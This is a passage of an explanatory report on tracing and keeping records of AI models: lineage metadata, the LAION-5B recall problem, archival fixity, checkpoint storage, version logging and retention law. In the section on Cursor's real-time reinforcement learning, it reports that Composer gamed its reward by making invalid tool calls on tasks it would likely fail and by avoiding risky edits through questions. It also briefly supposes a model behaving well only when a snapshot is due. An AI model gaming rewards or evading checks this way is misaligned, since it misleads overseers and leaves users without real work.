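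Uploaders also often leave out how they made a model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models from January 2025. More than half of the entries for licence and for method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or merging, were blank. Records across the whole site are probably less complete than those in the sample, because the study excluded models without a task label or an accessible configuration file, and the excluded models had far fewer downloads on average.

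Ajibode and colleagues trained software to predict the missing entries from configuration files and tags. This raised the number of chains with a known method at every step roughly fourfold, from 31,795 to 131,788. They describe this in their summary as an expansion of 75.9 per cent, but that figure is the share of the final total that the predictions added. The predictions are useful for surveying the site, but an investigator should treat them as leads, because the models' makers did not confirm them.

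Automatically generated bills of materials don't supply the missing information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had all the fields that CycloneDX requires, but the average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and only 39.35 per cent named any dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

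The scoring tool may be partly at fault. Some fields, such as intended use, were blank in every bill, although many model pages have a section on intended use. The fields that Erfan and colleagues measured also don't include the parent model, so a developer could raise its score without revealing which model it had built on.

### LAION-5B and the search for descendants

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it had identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion links to images, with captions. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators.

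Cesarano and Monperrus describe what followed as a "forward-lineage crisis". In their account, the Stanford report recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, but this could not be automated because no software connected the dataset to its descendants. The report's actual recommendation was somewhat narrower, covering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose developers had not added safety measures.

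Even the narrower version of the recommendation required a list of Stable Diffusion 1.5's descendants, which didn't exist. By then hobbyists and companies had made thousands of fine-tunes and merges of the model, and often merged the merges again. To follow the recommendation, a hosting site had to work out which of its models descended from version 1.5, then find out what safety measures each developer had applied. If every uploader had declared their model's parents by hash, the site could have listed the descendants in seconds by following those links in reverse. Finding the safety measures would have required a record of each developer's decisions.

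Links between datasets also matter for tracing descent. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on separately named subsets of LAION-5B, such as LAION-Aesthetics. A search of model records for "LAION-5B" would miss any model whose record named only the subset. The G7 elements include a link when one dataset is largely derived from another, which would have made it possible to find those models.

References to a parent model by name can also break. In August 2024, the company Runway removed its Hugging Face repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Parent links to that repository then led nowhere, although copies of the same weights remained available elsewhere and a hash would have matched them.

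Even a complete graph would not have shown whether a particular model had trained on any of the 1,008 images. A developer would need the list of items that remained after filtering the dataset to show that. Without the list, every descendant remains suspect, including those whose developers filtered carefully.

### When the parent belongs to another company

If the company in the example got Base from a supplier that keeps Web secret, its search for ancestors stops at Base, and it can't tell whether they include a recalled dataset. Undisclosed ancestors are normal. Hong and colleagues found them in 14 of the 15 families, including some that their developers call fully open. They could trace only 38 items for OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with 681 for OLMo 3. The difference reflects how much each developer disclosed and is weak evidence of which model has the simpler history.

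Apart from secrecy, another obstacle is that even a careful developer may check only a model's direct parents. Ai2 avoided using Llama models directly for OLMo 3 because of their licence. But one training stage used prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, which included prompts from another dataset, Big-Math, that Llama 3.1 had rewritten. Hong and colleagues call this a potential licence violation. Whether it is an actual violation depends on the licence terms, but Ai2 could hardly have assessed the risk without tracing the prompts back to Llama.

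Suppliers have reasons to withhold information about their models. Cesarano and Monperrus list data licences that forbid disclosure, trade secrets, and the fear that disclosure may increase their liability. A company that distilled a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service also has good reason not to list that model as a parent.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes an audit trail designed to work when each party has only part of the history. The customer's trail starts with the choice of base model. It records the exact release, whether the model came through an API or as files, the licence restrictions, and the documentation the customer relied on. It also includes the supplier's signed pointer to the full entry in the supplier's records. If something goes wrong, a regulator can use the pointer to demand that entry from the supplier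 without the customer seeing it.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed claims about a model's ancestry that reveal only selected facts. The supplier of Base might sign a statement that Web contains nothing from LAION-5B, and tie that statement to the hash of Base. SLSA already has a format for signed summaries of this kind, in which a verifier confirms that an artifact met a stated policy without passing on all the evidence. The customer then has to trust the verifier instead of reading the evidence.

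A summary covers only the questions its author thought of. If investigators find a problem in a different dataset two years later, the statement about LAION-5B won't help, and the customer will have to ask again. A safer contract would require the supplier to answer later questions and to keep its log long enough to do so. The supplier could also publish a hash of its full list of datasets when it releases the model, so that an inspector could later confirm that the list hadn't changed. It should add a secret random number to the list before hashing it, so that a competitor can't test guesses about the list against the hash.

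European food law makes ingredients traceable with very little disclosure. Each business must be able to identify its immediate suppliers and the businesses it supplied, so inspectors can trace a contaminated ingredient one step at a time. AI companies that sell access through an API could handle a recalled dataset in much the same way, because they know who their customers are. A developer that publishes open weights has no complete list of recipients, because anyone can download the files and pass them on. Tracing then depends on the people who make descendant models declaring the parent model, which few currently do.

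Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that disclosure will probably need regulatory or contractual pressure. The G7 elements are voluntary, so for now a customer's best chance of getting a supplier to disclose a model's ancestors is to make disclosure a condition of the purchase.

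## Continually retrained models and the requirement that records be fixed

A lineage graph can identify each model by its hash. But if a developer retrains a deployed model several times a day, a hash recorded in the morning may not match the model in use that afternoon. Records managers have faced a similar problem since organisations moved their work into databases.

### What archivists mean by fixed

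Module 3 of the International Council on Archives' 2008 requirements covers business software, such as payroll and ordering systems. The Council treats fixed content as a distinguishing feature of records. To count as authentic and reliable evidence, the content must reflect one point in time and be impossible to alter.

Business data usually works the other way. An ordering system holds each customer's current address, and when a customer moves, the new address replaces the old one. This keeps the system tidy, but the company can no longer use it to show where it sent a parcel last year. The Council suggests several remedies:

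- Keep previous values. In one of its examples, an insurer's software updates the value of insured assets every year but moves the old figure to a separate field. The insurer keeps three years of old figures because customers have three years to make a claim.
- Export a fixed report. When a lender finishes processing a loan application, its software can generate an account of the process and send it to a records system.
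- Save a read-only historical copy of the database.

The Council expects an organisation to keep only changes to data that the organisation has identified as evidence. An AI developer would therefore have to decide which states of a model it might need to account for. A sensible minimum is every state that answered a user or that someone tested or approved. A state that existed for one step in the middle of a training run, and wasn't used outside that run, has much less value as evidence.

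### Duranti and Thibodeau on documents that change

The first phase of InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records, examined 22 systems and found records in only 12, mainly because the contents of the others weren't fixed or stable. *The InterPARES 2 Project (2002–2007)* (Duranti, 2007) says that most systems that should contain records do not, which is a somewhat stronger claim than that count supports.

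The second phase studied interactive art, scientific systems and online government services. Drawing on this work, Duranti and Thibodeau (2006), in *The Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Environments*, sorted digital documents by how they change. Simplified, their scheme looks like this:

| Kind of document | What can change | Example | Can it be a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
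| Static | Only how the reader views it | A letter, or a snapshot of a web page | Yes |
| Interactive, with fixed rules | What each user sees | An online sales catalogue | Yes, if the author set limits on the variation |
| Dynamic | The stored data, outside data or the rules themselves | A map that each update overwrites | Usually not while it keeps changing |

The catalogue qualifies because it has what Duranti and Thibodeau call "bounded variability". Two shoppers may see different pages, but both pages are built from the same stored data under the same rules, and the same clicks would bring up the same page again. *Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Digital Environments* (Preston, 2006) defines bounded variability as variation that doesn't compromise the essence of the record or its author's intent.

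A deployed model with frozen weights is a lot like the catalogue. Its answers differ because users ask different things. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so to reproduce an answer a developer would also need the random seed and the rest of the served model. Even with these, rounding might change a word.

Duranti and Thibodeau also distinguish records that preserve a past event, such as a recording of a concert, from those that make future events possible, such as a musical score. They call software that carries out the action itself an "enabling" record. It works only in digital form, and while in use it must stay in the system that created it or in one that works identically.

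A checkpoint fits this description well, since a printout of its weights would be useless and it can't run without compatible software. A conversation transcript is more like the concert recording. If a transcript contains a dangerous answer, an investigator needs the checkpoint to measure how often the model would give that answer again.

Duranti and Thibodeau's clearest example of lost evidence is VanMap, a digital map the City of Vancouver used in providing services. City departments, including the police and the fire service, supplied its data, and each update overwrote the data before it. Suppose an official refused a building permit in March because the map showed a water main under the site, and engineers corrected the main's position in April. After that, the city could not have reproduced the map the official relied on. Duranti and Thibodeau concluded that VanMap kept no records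 of the business it supported. They recommended saving a history file before every update, along with a description of how each city process used the map.

They were more pessimistic about software that can change itself. They thought it couldn't meet the requirement for fixed content and form, because nobody can later recall which process produced a given output, so the organisation would have to modify the system.

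It isn't obvious whether a retrained model belongs with VanMap or with self-changing software. The program that runs a model treats the weights as data, but the weights also determine how the model responds, so changing them is much like rewriting rules. The boundary between the classes was also unsettled in 2006. Preston's slides from that February put documents with frequently changing data in the class with fixed rules, while the published article puts them in the dynamic class. The classification matters less to an investigator than whether anyone saved the model's earlier state.

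Duranti and Thibodeau also had a reservation about saved states, because freezing a dynamic document creates a different document that can't do the original's job. This is true of a weather site, since yesterday's snapshot can't show today's temperature. A saved checkpoint loses much less. It no longer learns, but anyone who loads it can give it new prompts and get much the same responses it would have given on the day it was saved. This makes a checkpoint unusually good evidence of a changing system.

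### Keeping the last state and a log of changes

In a footnote, Duranti and Thibodeau discuss an idea from the first phase of InterPARES that an organisation could let an item change freely, then keep its final state and a complete log of the changes. They considered this sound in principle if the organisation actually used the final state and log together as its record, but thought such use very unlikely because it would be "highly impractical".

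SharePoint now does much the same for documents, and a log of exact changes would work for weights too. Let $w_k$ be the file of weights after update $k$, and let $\oplus$ be an operation that compares two files bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Then

$$d_k = w_k \oplus w_{k-1}, \qquad w_{k-1} = w_k \oplus d_k$$

The developer stores the difference $d_k$ after each update, and can then work backwards from the final weights to recover any earlier version bit for bit. If the differences were computed by ordinary subtraction, rounding could leave small errors in the recovered weights.

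Each difference file is as large as the weights before compression, and it compresses better when more weights have stayed the same. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, a weight near 0.0137 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so a much smaller adjustment leaves the stored value unchanged. Reinforcement learning often makes very small adjustments, so successive versions may share many stored weights. A developer would have to measure the saving on its own runs. It should also keep a full copy every week or so, because one damaged difference file would otherwise make every earlier version unrecoverable.

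### The case for fluid records

Some archivists think the emphasis on fixity is misplaced. Sue McKemmish, an Australian archival scholar, described a record as "always in a process of becoming", and Barbara Reed wrote in 2005 that records are fluid by nature. They belong to a school that sees a record as gaining new context for as long as people use it. For example, a routine letter of complaint may become evidence in a public inquiry ten years later, which changes its meaning but not its words.

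The same happens to checkpoints. When a developer saves one in March, the record may contain little more than the checkpoint's settings and test scores. In June an engineer discovers that the scoring code was faulty, and in September another team uses the checkpoint as the parent of a new model. The metadata should grow to include both facts.

None of this requires the weights to change, and McKemmish accepted that a record's content and structure can be seen as fixed. If the developer had overwritten the March checkpoint, the June discovery would be attached to a model that no longer existed. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it sounds. Duranti and Thibodeau also accept that a record is whatever its creator treats as one, as long as the creator can keep it and find it again.

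### From periodic releases to weights that change in place

Periodic releases are easy to keep as fixed records because each has its own weights. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, numbers the major releases of its Composer model and can hash and store the weights of each one. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, that version and Composer 2 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Readers can't tell from the version numbers whether Composer 2.5 also inherited anything from Composer 2, but they could from a manifest that named its parents.

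Cursor also provides a well-documented example of much faster retraining. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a process that can produce a new version of Composer every five hours. The tutorial site Daily Dose of DS dates their description to March 2026. The process works like this:

1. Software collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and turns the users' reactions into reward signals.
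2. Training software uses those signals to adjust all the model's weights.
3. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint.

At full speed, this would produce 1,752 versions a year. Each one is a finished checkpoint that went through tests before it reached users, so it is as fixed as a model released once a year. Continual retraining doesn't violate the archivists' requirement as long as the developer keeps the checkpoints. Jackson and colleagues don't mention whether Cursor keeps them.

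Another problem with this speed is that small declines can add up. Suppose each version scores 0.05 points lower than the one before on a safety test, which is too little to notice. After 100 versions, or about three weeks, the score has dropped five points, although every version passed when compared with its predecessor. The developer can catch this by also comparing each version with a fixed baseline, so it has to keep that baseline.

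The training process also changes between versions. Cursor's software originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples earned no negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward code. Someone investigating odd behaviour in a particular week would need to know which reward code had shaped that week's versions.

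The lineage also becomes very long. Each version is trained from the previous one and users' reactions to it, so a year of updates could add more than a thousand versions. A fault in the reward code that went unnoticed for a month could influence every later version, including those trained after the repair.

The difficult case is a model whose software overwrites its weights in the servers' memory while the model is in use, without saving a file for each state. Some recommendation systems already receive new weights every few minutes. Each in-place update erases the previous state, as updates did in VanMap.

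Saving every state of a continually retrained model may be infeasible. A two-terabyte model that changed every minute would have 525,600 states a year, and storing them all would take more than an exabyte (a million terabytes). For marketing websites that adapt continually, Duranti and Thibodeau suggest choosing points at which the system produces a document of its current state. The points can be scheduled, random or triggered by particular events.

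A developer could combine all of these, for example by saving the weights every two hours, at a few random times each day, and whenever a safety monitor raises an alarm. The random copies would make it harder to arrange for the model to behave well only when a copy was due. If the model gave a harmful answer between two saved states, an investigator could test both. If both give the same harmful answer, the state in between probably would have too, though this is weaker evidence than a copy of the weights that produced the original answer.

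### The cost of an update every two hours

Twelve updates a day come to 4,380 versions a year. For a model with a trillion weights, the storage depends heavily on what the developer saves:

| What the developer saves | Each version | 4,380 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and optimizer state | 14 terabytes | 61.3 petabytes |
| Weights only | 2 terabytes | 8.76 petabytes |
| An adapter | 1 gigabyte | 4.4 terabytes |
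| A manifest | 40 kilobytes | 175 megabytes |

Adapters need much less storage because the base model stays the same and the developer stores it only once. Including that copy, the year's history would take up 6.4 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the space full weights would need.

Duranti and Thibodeau describe a medieval equivalent. To save effort, notaries noted only the names, date and property for each deed on the corner of a parchment and kept the standard wording in a separate book. If anyone needed the complete deed, even generations later, a notary could produce it from the two. The method depended on knowing which wording went with which note, just as an adapter depends on its exact base model.

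Only developers who train adapters get this saving. Cursor's process adjusts all the weights, so its developers would have to store full copies or compressed differences.

Full copies may still be affordable. If archive storage costs one dollar per terabyte per month, keeping a year's worth of weights from a trillion-weight model retrained twelve times a day would cost about $8,760 a month. That is a small sum for a company that can afford so much retraining. Backups, retrieval and faster storage for recent versions would add to the cost, but a large developer could hardly argue that saving the versions it deployed was impossible.

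### Which version answered at 14:07?

Even a complete set of checkpoints doesn't show which one a particular user reached. Developers usually replace a model gradually, so two versions may be running at once. This fictional deployment log covers 100 servers on one afternoon:

| Time | Event | Servers on version 811 | Servers on version 812 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | Version 812 passes its tests | 100 | 0 |
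| 14:00 | Rollout begins | 90 | 10 |
| 14:07 | A user asks a question | 60 | 40 |
| 14:20 | Rollout ends | 0 | 100 |
| 14:31 | Engineer restores version 811 after complaints | 100 | 0 |

If the servers share requests equally, the log shows a 60 per cent chance that version 811 answered at 14:07, but it can't confirm which version did. An investigator who assumed that the newest version was always in use would also be wrong about every request after 14:31.

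Experiments add to the uncertainty because two people who choose the same setting in the same minute can get different weights. Jackson and colleagues tested changes to Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users of "Auto", a setting that chooses a model for the user. They report that 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

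The solution is to log the version with every request. Each entry should include:

- the request's ID, with its start and finish times
- the server that handled it, and the user's test group if there was an experiment
- the hash of a manifest for the served model, covering the weights, any adapter, the system prompt, filters, settings and software version
- the random seed, if the developer wants to be able to reproduce the answer.

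Each new combination of weights, prompt and filters needs its own manifest, even if only one word of the prompt has changed.

Logging the model's SHA-256 hash with each request takes little space. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a billion requests would add 32 gigabytes. The server should write the entry when it loads the model and handles the request, because reconstructing it later from the rollout schedule would miss servers that failed to update.

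A developer should also log each call to the model separately. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. If the model is updated every five hours, one version could plan a change to a program and the next could write it. A single version number for the whole session would then be wrong for part of the work.

### The FDA approves a plan for future changes

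Medical regulators have had to deal with models that change after approval. A device that detects tumours in scans may improve if its maker retrains it on data from new patients, but the regulator reviewed an earlier version.

In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates it to 18 August 2025 and describes the December 2024 text as initial guidance, but that text was already final, as RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported when it came out.

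Both editions call for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives more detail and requires the methods to include pass marks that the manufacturer sets in advance. The guidance covers models that people update manually and those that software updates automatically ("continuous learning"). According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the FDA recommends limiting the number of planned modifications and stating whether each will be manual or automatic.

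FDA guidance isn't binding, but an approved plan has legal force. Under the 2024 text, a manufacturer that departs from its plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and selling such a device across state lines is illegal. The manufacturer should document each change and why it concluded that the plan allowed it. The FDA also recommends telling users what has changed, how the device now performs and which data the manufacturer used, and suggests a version history as one way to do this. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the 2025 edition likewise covers labelling and quality-system duties.

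This approach applies something like bounded variability to retraining. The model may change, but the rules for changing it stay fixed until the FDA approves new ones. But a plan doesn't preserve the versions made under it, so a manufacturer would still need to keep a copy of each version to show how the device behaved on a given day.

US law also provides a fixed point of comparison. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device's maker must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This prevents a long series of small updates from gradually shifting the standard. A developer runs the same risk if it compares each new model only with the previous one.

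### The EU's draft rule for drug factories

European regulators have proposed much stricter rules for drug manufacturing. *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft from PIC/S, would apply to AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S is an international association of medicines inspectorates that develops manufacturing rules jointly with the EU.

The draft covers only static models, which it defines as frozen models whose parameters have been "finally set". Models that keep learning during use "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications". The draft also excludes models that can give different outputs for identical inputs, and lists large language models among the technologies that shouldn't be used for critical tasks.

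After testing a model, the factory would have to document any change to the model, the system around it, the process it supports or the physical objects it examines, and decide whether to test again. This is close to treating the whole served model as the thing to control. The factory would also need effective ways to detect unauthorised changes. For the model file, it could easily do this by regularly checking the hash of the weights.

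A static model doesn't have to be permanent. A factory could retrain its tablet-inspection model every month, provided that it froze each new version and assessed the change before using that version. It is less clear whether the definition would cover a model that is replaced by software every five hours, because each checkpoint would be frozen but the system as a whole would still be learning from use.

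The draft may change considerably. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, according to *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers. EMA (2026), the EU's medicines agency, reported in February that it had received about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. Many respondents opposed banning whole technologies and wanted rules based on the risk of each use, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the agency then scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July and was reconsidering the exclusion of adaptive and generative models. In an update of 19 October, IntuitionLabs still treated the text as a consultation draft.

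The draft EU rule would be simpler for an investigator, because each approval would correspond to one set of weights. The FDA's approach suits frequent retraining better, but it depends on how well the manufacturer writes the plan. Cursor's repairs to its reward code show why such a plan is hard to write. If the plan had barred all changes to the reward code, Cursor would have needed permission before correcting either fault, but a plan that allowed any change would have set no real limit. A workable plan could let engineers correct such faults at once if they save the old and new code, list the model versions trained with the faulty code, and test the next version against the fixed baseline.

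## What must be kept, for how long, and what must be deleted

A developer that deploys a new version of its model every two hours has 4,380 versions after a year, and will eventually want to delete most of them. Records managers decide in advance what to keep and for how long, using a disposition authority. This approved rule identifies a class of records, sets a retention period, defines the event that starts the period, and specifies what happens to the records when it ends.

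The US National Archives issues retention rules to federal agencies. Under its General Records Schedule 3.1, an agency may destroy a computer system's development records five years after it replaces the system with a new iteration or shuts it down.

The Archives did not write that schedule for AI models, and its trigger would be awkward to apply to them. The retention period for the previous version would start after two hours if every retrained version counts as a new iteration, but it may not start for a year if only a major release counts. A schedule for models would therefore have to define when one version replaces another.

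A retention schedule adopted in advance also protects a company that deletes records in good faith. If the company deletes a poor safety result a week after a customer complains, it will look guilty even if the deletion was routine. It can defend itself much better if the schedule predates the complaint.

### What the law requires developers to keep

AI laws set some retention periods, but the main ones do not require developers to keep the model weights themselves. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which are classified by their use (such as screening job applicants), and general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a language model could therefore fall under the high-risk rules while the model's supplier falls under the general-purpose rules. The table also covers the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose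 models and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models.

| Rule | What the developer keeps | How long | History or current description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk documentation | Design, data, test reports and changes | 10 years from going on the market | Some of both |
| AI Act, high-risk logs | Events while the system operates | At least six months | A history of use, not of training |
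| AI Act, general-purpose models | A description of the model, its training and its tests | The main duty sets no period | Current description |
| EU Code of Practice | A standard form and its earlier versions | 10 years from going on the market | A history of descriptions |
| SB 53 | Published safety policies and release reports | Five years for any text the developer redacts | A series of snapshots |

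The high-risk documentation comes closest to a record in ISO's sense. It must explain how the current version relates to earlier ones, describe relevant changes over the system's life, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The European Union's *Article 18 Documentation keeping* (2024) requires the developer to keep this documentation available to the authorities, along with any changes an outside assessor approved. The ten years run from the day the system goes on the market, so if an employer is still using the recruitment tool in its twelfth year, the developer may already have destroyed the original documentation.

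The logs can disappear much sooner. Under the European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires developers to keep these logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the company may be able to show how it designed the tool but not what the tool did with the application. The same mismatch between document and log hid the deleted draft in the SharePoint example.

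These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October. The timeline gives 29 May as the regulation's adoption date, which conflicts with the date on the regulation itself.

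The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, where the data came from and how much computing they used, and they must keep the document up to date. However, a developer can keep it current by overwriting March's description with June's, just as VanMap's updates overwrote the old map. The Act does set a ten-year retention period for the copy held by a foreign developer's EU representative. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

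The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fixes the overwriting problem for companies that sign it. They complete a Model Documentation Form, update it as the model changes and keep the earlier versions. On the form, they also provide evidence of the model's authenticity where available, such as a hash for downloadable weights or a web address for an online service. The web address is much weaker evidence because, like a model alias, it can stay the same while the model behind it changes.

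The form also covers a parent model only if it is a general-purpose model already on the market that the developer modified or fine-tuned. The developer of Mini, the small model in the earlier lineage example, would have nothing to list, since Mini's teacher was never released and distillation is not fine-tuning. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't include the form.

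### When does a modified model count as new?

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the original developer differently from everyone else. They count all of the original developer's later work on the same large pretraining run as part of one model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. A developer that pretrained a model and then updated it every five hours would produce 1,752 sets of weights a year, which the guidelines would count as one model. Each set would need its own manifest to record the details that this legal category doesn't capture.

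A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the threshold is $10^{24}$. A fine-tune that took $2 \times 10^{22}$ would fall far below the threshold, even if it removed the model's safety training. A company whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document only that modification.

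This is a workable way to divide legal duties, since companies can usually estimate how much computing they used. But an investigator can learn little from it about how far the model's behaviour changed.

### Two American state laws

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a report whenever they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, a phrase the law does not define. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. After materially changing it, they have 30 days to publish the new text and their reasons. Anyone who saved each published version could build a history of a developer's policies, but the law does not require an account of which data and settings produced a particular checkpoint.

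New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further. It would have required developers to keep dated revisions of their safety protocol, and test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. That is a better trigger than the EU's because the retention period can't end while people are still using the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead follows California's approach of published frameworks and reports.

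### The logging standard and the White House Accord

Standards could add the detail that these laws leave out. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing the most relevant one, ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. A catalogue entry for the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists publication for June 2027.

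Smith explains that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, will connect this technical text to Article 12 of the AI Act. Companies that follow an approved European standard of this type are legally presumed to comply. The companion was still an early draft in June. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, lists the draft's topics, which include choosing the events to log, monitoring after sale and remote biometric identification, but not training. The two standards should help show what a served model did, but a developer will probably have to look elsewhere for rules on restarts, data order or parent checkpoints.

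Other European standards are also unlikely to fill the gap soon. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The nearest equivalent in the United States is a set of internal standards that companies have promised to write. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The accord calls for controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all.

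Under the deadlines that followed in December, the companies must announce by 31 December 2026 how they will put the controls in place, and must have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

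Neither Mascellino's account of the Accord nor the published deadlines mention keeping records. An auditor who arrives in February can watch a control operate that day, but needs records to find out whether it operated in November. The January standards would be a good place to require a hash for every checkpoint that staff test or deploy, and a minimum retention period for the logs.

### Pressure to delete

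Privacy law can instead require deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long companies may keep personal data and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. Deleting a person's messages from a dataset doesn't remove the messages' influence from model weights already trained on them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that regulators could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data if lesser measures were not enough.

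The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has already ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company it accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos, as well as some of the photos. The FTC obtained similar terms from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops. The models in these cases were all much smaller than today's leading language models.

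The orders covered models derived even partly from the data at issue, so a company needs a lineage graph to identify accurately which models it must delete. In the earlier example, the graph would let the company argue for keeping Support, the fine-tune that the client's documents could not have affected. Without the graph, the company might delete a model unnecessarily or miss one that the order covers.

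The risk of theft is another reason to delete old checkpoints. In 2024 the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack the security of model weights, and recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems. An archive of old checkpoints adds copies, including some from before safety training. A developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the archive, disconnecting it from networks and requiring two people to open it.

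Run logs are also sensitive because they contain trade secrets. A record of data mixtures, failed settings and repairs could be more useful to a competitor than an old checkpoint, since it would help train the competitor's next model. This is a reason to restrict access to the logs, but a weak reason to destroy them, because the developer needs the same information.

### Keeping the record after deleting the weights

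Deleting a checkpoint need not delete its history, and ISO 16175 already calls for key metadata to outlive a destroyed record. For a checkpoint, a useful deletion record would contain:

- the manifest, with the hash of every deleted file
- the checkpoint's parents and known descendants
- its test results, and the hash of the served model in which it ran
- the rule or court order that authorised the deletion
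- who approved it, who carried it out and when
- the location of every known copy, including backups, and what happened to each.

An investigator could then use the deletion record to establish which model had existed, how the developer had made it and why it was deleted. The record can't fully replace weights that someone may need to test, because the investigator couldn't run the deleted model on new inputs.

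Personal data inside an append-only log is harder to delete. If a developer erases a person's name from entry $i$ of the hash chain described earlier, an auditor can no longer recompute that entry's hash. The developer can avoid this by building the chain from a fingerprint of each entry instead:

$$c_i = H(r_i \,\Vert\, e_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, c_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $r_i$ is a secret random number used only once, and $c_i$ is the fingerprint of the two together. When someone has a right to erasure, the developer destroys $e_i$ and $r_i$ but keeps $c_i$. An auditor can still check every link in the chain, and the random number stops anyone from recovering the deleted name by testing guesses against the fingerprint. It would protect a supplier's secret list of datasets in the same way. Erasure permanently removes everything in the entry, so names are better kept in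 separate entries from settings and scores. Whether the remaining fingerprint counts as personal data is a legal question.

### Litigation holds and promises to keep weights

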